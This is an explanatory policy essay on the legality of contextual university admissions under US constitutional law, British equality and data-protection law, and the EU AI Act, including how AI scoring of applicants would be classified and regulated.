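If correlation alone made a criterion unlawful, colleges would have to stop using test scores too. The same slide shows that 32.5% of underrepresented applicants scored below 26 on the MCAT, compared with 14.8% of other applicants.

Under the US Constitution, whether a policy discriminates depends mainly on intent. In a 1979 case about job preferences for military veterans, nearly all of them men, the Supreme Court held that a state discriminates only if it adopts a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Bondi's memo broadly follows this test, and Henderson's remarks are damaging because the test concerns intent.

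Intent is harder to judge when motives are mixed. Davis says its admissions model prioritizes California's workforce needs. A dean might sincerely want more doctors for poor towns and also be pleased that the class became more diverse. A court would have to ask whether the school would have adopted the same policy without the racial motive. Davis could answer more convincingly if it had judged the scale by how many graduates went to work in those towns.

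The federal position also creates a dilemma for colleges. The memo advises them to check whether neutral criteria act as proxies, which is hard to do without looking at racial results. Yet in the Davis letter, the U.S. Department of Justice objects that the University of California judges its race-neutral measures by their racial outcomes. The Department might distinguish between looking for a problem and measuring progress towards a target, but both can use the same data. A college would be wise to record its reason for the check before it sees the results.

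The Supreme Court decided in a 1976 case about a recruitment test for police officers that an unequal effect on racial groups is not enough to make a public body's policy unconstitutional. Such an effect can still be evidence of intent, but whether a policy has one depends on the comparison used. At Thomas Jefferson, Asian American pupils received 54% of offers, a much smaller share than the year before but still higher than their share of applicants, about 49%. The appeals court thought the comparison with applicants was more relevant. Effect matters more for employers, because federal employment law lets a rejected candidate challenge a neutral test that disproportionately excludes a protected group, unless the employer can show that the job requires it.

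### The British guide and equality law

The contextual admissions guide that Universities UK published in July 2026 applies to universities and colleges in England that have signed the sector's Fair Admissions Code of Practice. It is not legislation. It deals mainly with British applicants to undergraduate courses, but suggests that its principles can also be used by other institutions and for postgraduate courses. Scotland has its own system, in which universities' policies are closely tied to national targets for access.

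A university that follows the guide should:

- publish and justify its indicators and weights
- combine several measures, since none captures an applicant's circumstances fully
- use verified national data where possible, while giving applicants a way to report what the data miss
- avoid double counting
- provide more academic support after entry when it makes larger reductions
- track continuation, completion and degree results, and revise the policy in light of them.

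Universities also must not use contextual offers to secure acceptances. For example, a university should not tell an applicant that her AAB contextual offer will expire if she doesn't commit by Friday. This rule is sensible because many universities are short of students, and lower offers are an easy way to fill places.

Some of these duties can conflict. A policy with several measures is harder to explain, and the guide leaves each university to find a balance. Under the guide, offer letters should also explain why an applicant qualified, without intruding on her privacy or describing her only by what she lacks. A university could put a short explanation in the letter and the details in the applicant's private account.

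Social class is not a protected characteristic in British law, so a university may openly favour poorer applicants. But under the Equality Act 2010, a rule whose effect is to disadvantage people who share a protected characteristic, such as age, race or sex, is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A university that relied entirely on free-meal records from UCAS could breach the Act, because the records cover only applicants aged 18 and 19. It could reduce this risk by accepting other evidence of low income from older applicants.

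The Act doesn't require Cardiff to be cautious about counting disability, because it lets universities treat disabled applicants more favourably than others. But a bonus for belonging to an ethnic group would normally be direct discrimination, though there is a narrow exception for positive action.

### Automated decisions and personal data

British data protection law applies to spreadsheets as well as language models. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. If such a decision has a significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. European regulators have long given university admission as an example of a significant decision. If software refuses Megan a contextual offer and nobody looks at her case, she should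 have these rights. A member of staff who approves 500 results in an afternoon probably isn't meaningfully involved in those decisions.

The Act is stricter about special categories of data, which include health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. An organisation can't use these for a significant, solely automated decision without explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Family income, postcode and time in care are not special categories, so a points formula can usually include them. Free-text answers are riskier because an applicant who explains why she is estranged from her parents may reveal her sexual orientation or religion, and one who describes caring for her mother may reveal her mother's diagnosis. A tick-box with confirmation from a school or social worker would give the university what it needs with much less intrusion.

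Applicants also have a general right to see the data an organisation holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. Megan could probably get her Cardiff score by asking, though not necessarily the weights used to calculate it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is stricter than the new British rules. It bans significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that a lender relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, a supplier of disadvantage scores could be responsible for a decision even if a university sends the rejection letter.

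### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, which include any system intended to determine admission to education at any level or to recruit people, for example by filtering applications or evaluating candidates. Systems that do only minor or preparatory work don't count as high-risk unless they profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation. A model that scores an applicant's disadvantage does this, so it would be high-risk even if application readers were free to ignore the score.

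A fixed formula probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Cardiff's points would clearly be excluded if staff chose them. The Davis weights are a less clear case, because a statistical procedure derived them from data. A language model that rates hardship clearly meets the definition.

The provider of a high-risk system (normally its developer) must manage risks, use suitable training data, document and test the system, and design it so people can oversee it. The university or employer that uses the system must assign competent staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is in use. Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's part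 in a decision that significantly affects them.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them a few days before that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delays them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for education and employment, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The right to an explanation was not postponed, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which was, so applicants may not be able to use the right before 2 December 2027.

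A supplier that lawfully puts a recruitment model on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design after that date without meeting the high-risk rules, until it changes the design significantly. A private employer could therefore buy a 2027 model in 2029 that doesn't have to meet those rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It isn't obvious whether retraining a model each year on new applicants counts as a significant change, so universities that buy one should settle this with the supplier in the contract.

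The EU AI Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market wherever they are based, including British and American suppliers, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

A university that asks a general-purpose chatbot to rate applicants' hardship may take on the provider's duties, because it has turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, but under the European Union's amended text it is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The university could then have to give regulators documents it cannot produce.

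The 2026 changes also make it easier to test for bias. Organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as those that build them, may now process data on ethnicity, health and other special categories when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, and they must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. The permission covers testing, and probably doesn't allow a university to give an individual applicant a bonus for ethnicity. A university doesn't need this permission if it only wants to test whether its model is unfair to poor applicants, because family income is not a special category.

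### Which designs fit the rules

| Design | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published bonus for low family income | Easiest to defend, if the college chose it to help poor applicants | Fits the guide well as one of several measures | Normally outside the AI Act |
| Published points for postcode and school | Riskier, because the memo singles out geographic targeting | Acceptable alongside individual indicators | Normally outside the AI Act |
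| Score shown to readers in holistic review | Readers' notes and emails can become evidence of intent | Hard to publish a weight that each reader sets | High-risk if an AI model produces the score |
| Weights learned from past decisions | May carry over racial preferences from before 2023 | Hard to explain, and needs real human involvement or the safeguards | High-risk |
| Language model's rating of essays | Rewards the kind of obstacle story that the memo warns about | Relies on unverified claims and may pick up health or ethnicity | High-risk, and the university may count as the provider |
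| Bonus based on a privilege score for race | Unlawful under the 2023 ruling | Normally direct discrimination | Needs special-category data and is probably unlawful |

A published bonus for low family income faces the fewest obstacles. In Britain, selectors would usually have to use free school meals as a proxy for income. American colleges often have income figures from financial aid forms, but those with need-blind admissions don't show these figures to selectors. They could tell selectors only whether an applicant's family income is low, but even that would mean relaxing the need-blind principle.

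A language model that only extracts facts for a published formula should be easier to defend than one that rates hardship directly. It might qualify for the AI Act's exception for preparatory work, if regulators accept that listing facts about an applicant is not profiling. A university relying on the exception should get advice before it buys the system, because the provider has to document why the exception applies before the system goes on the market.
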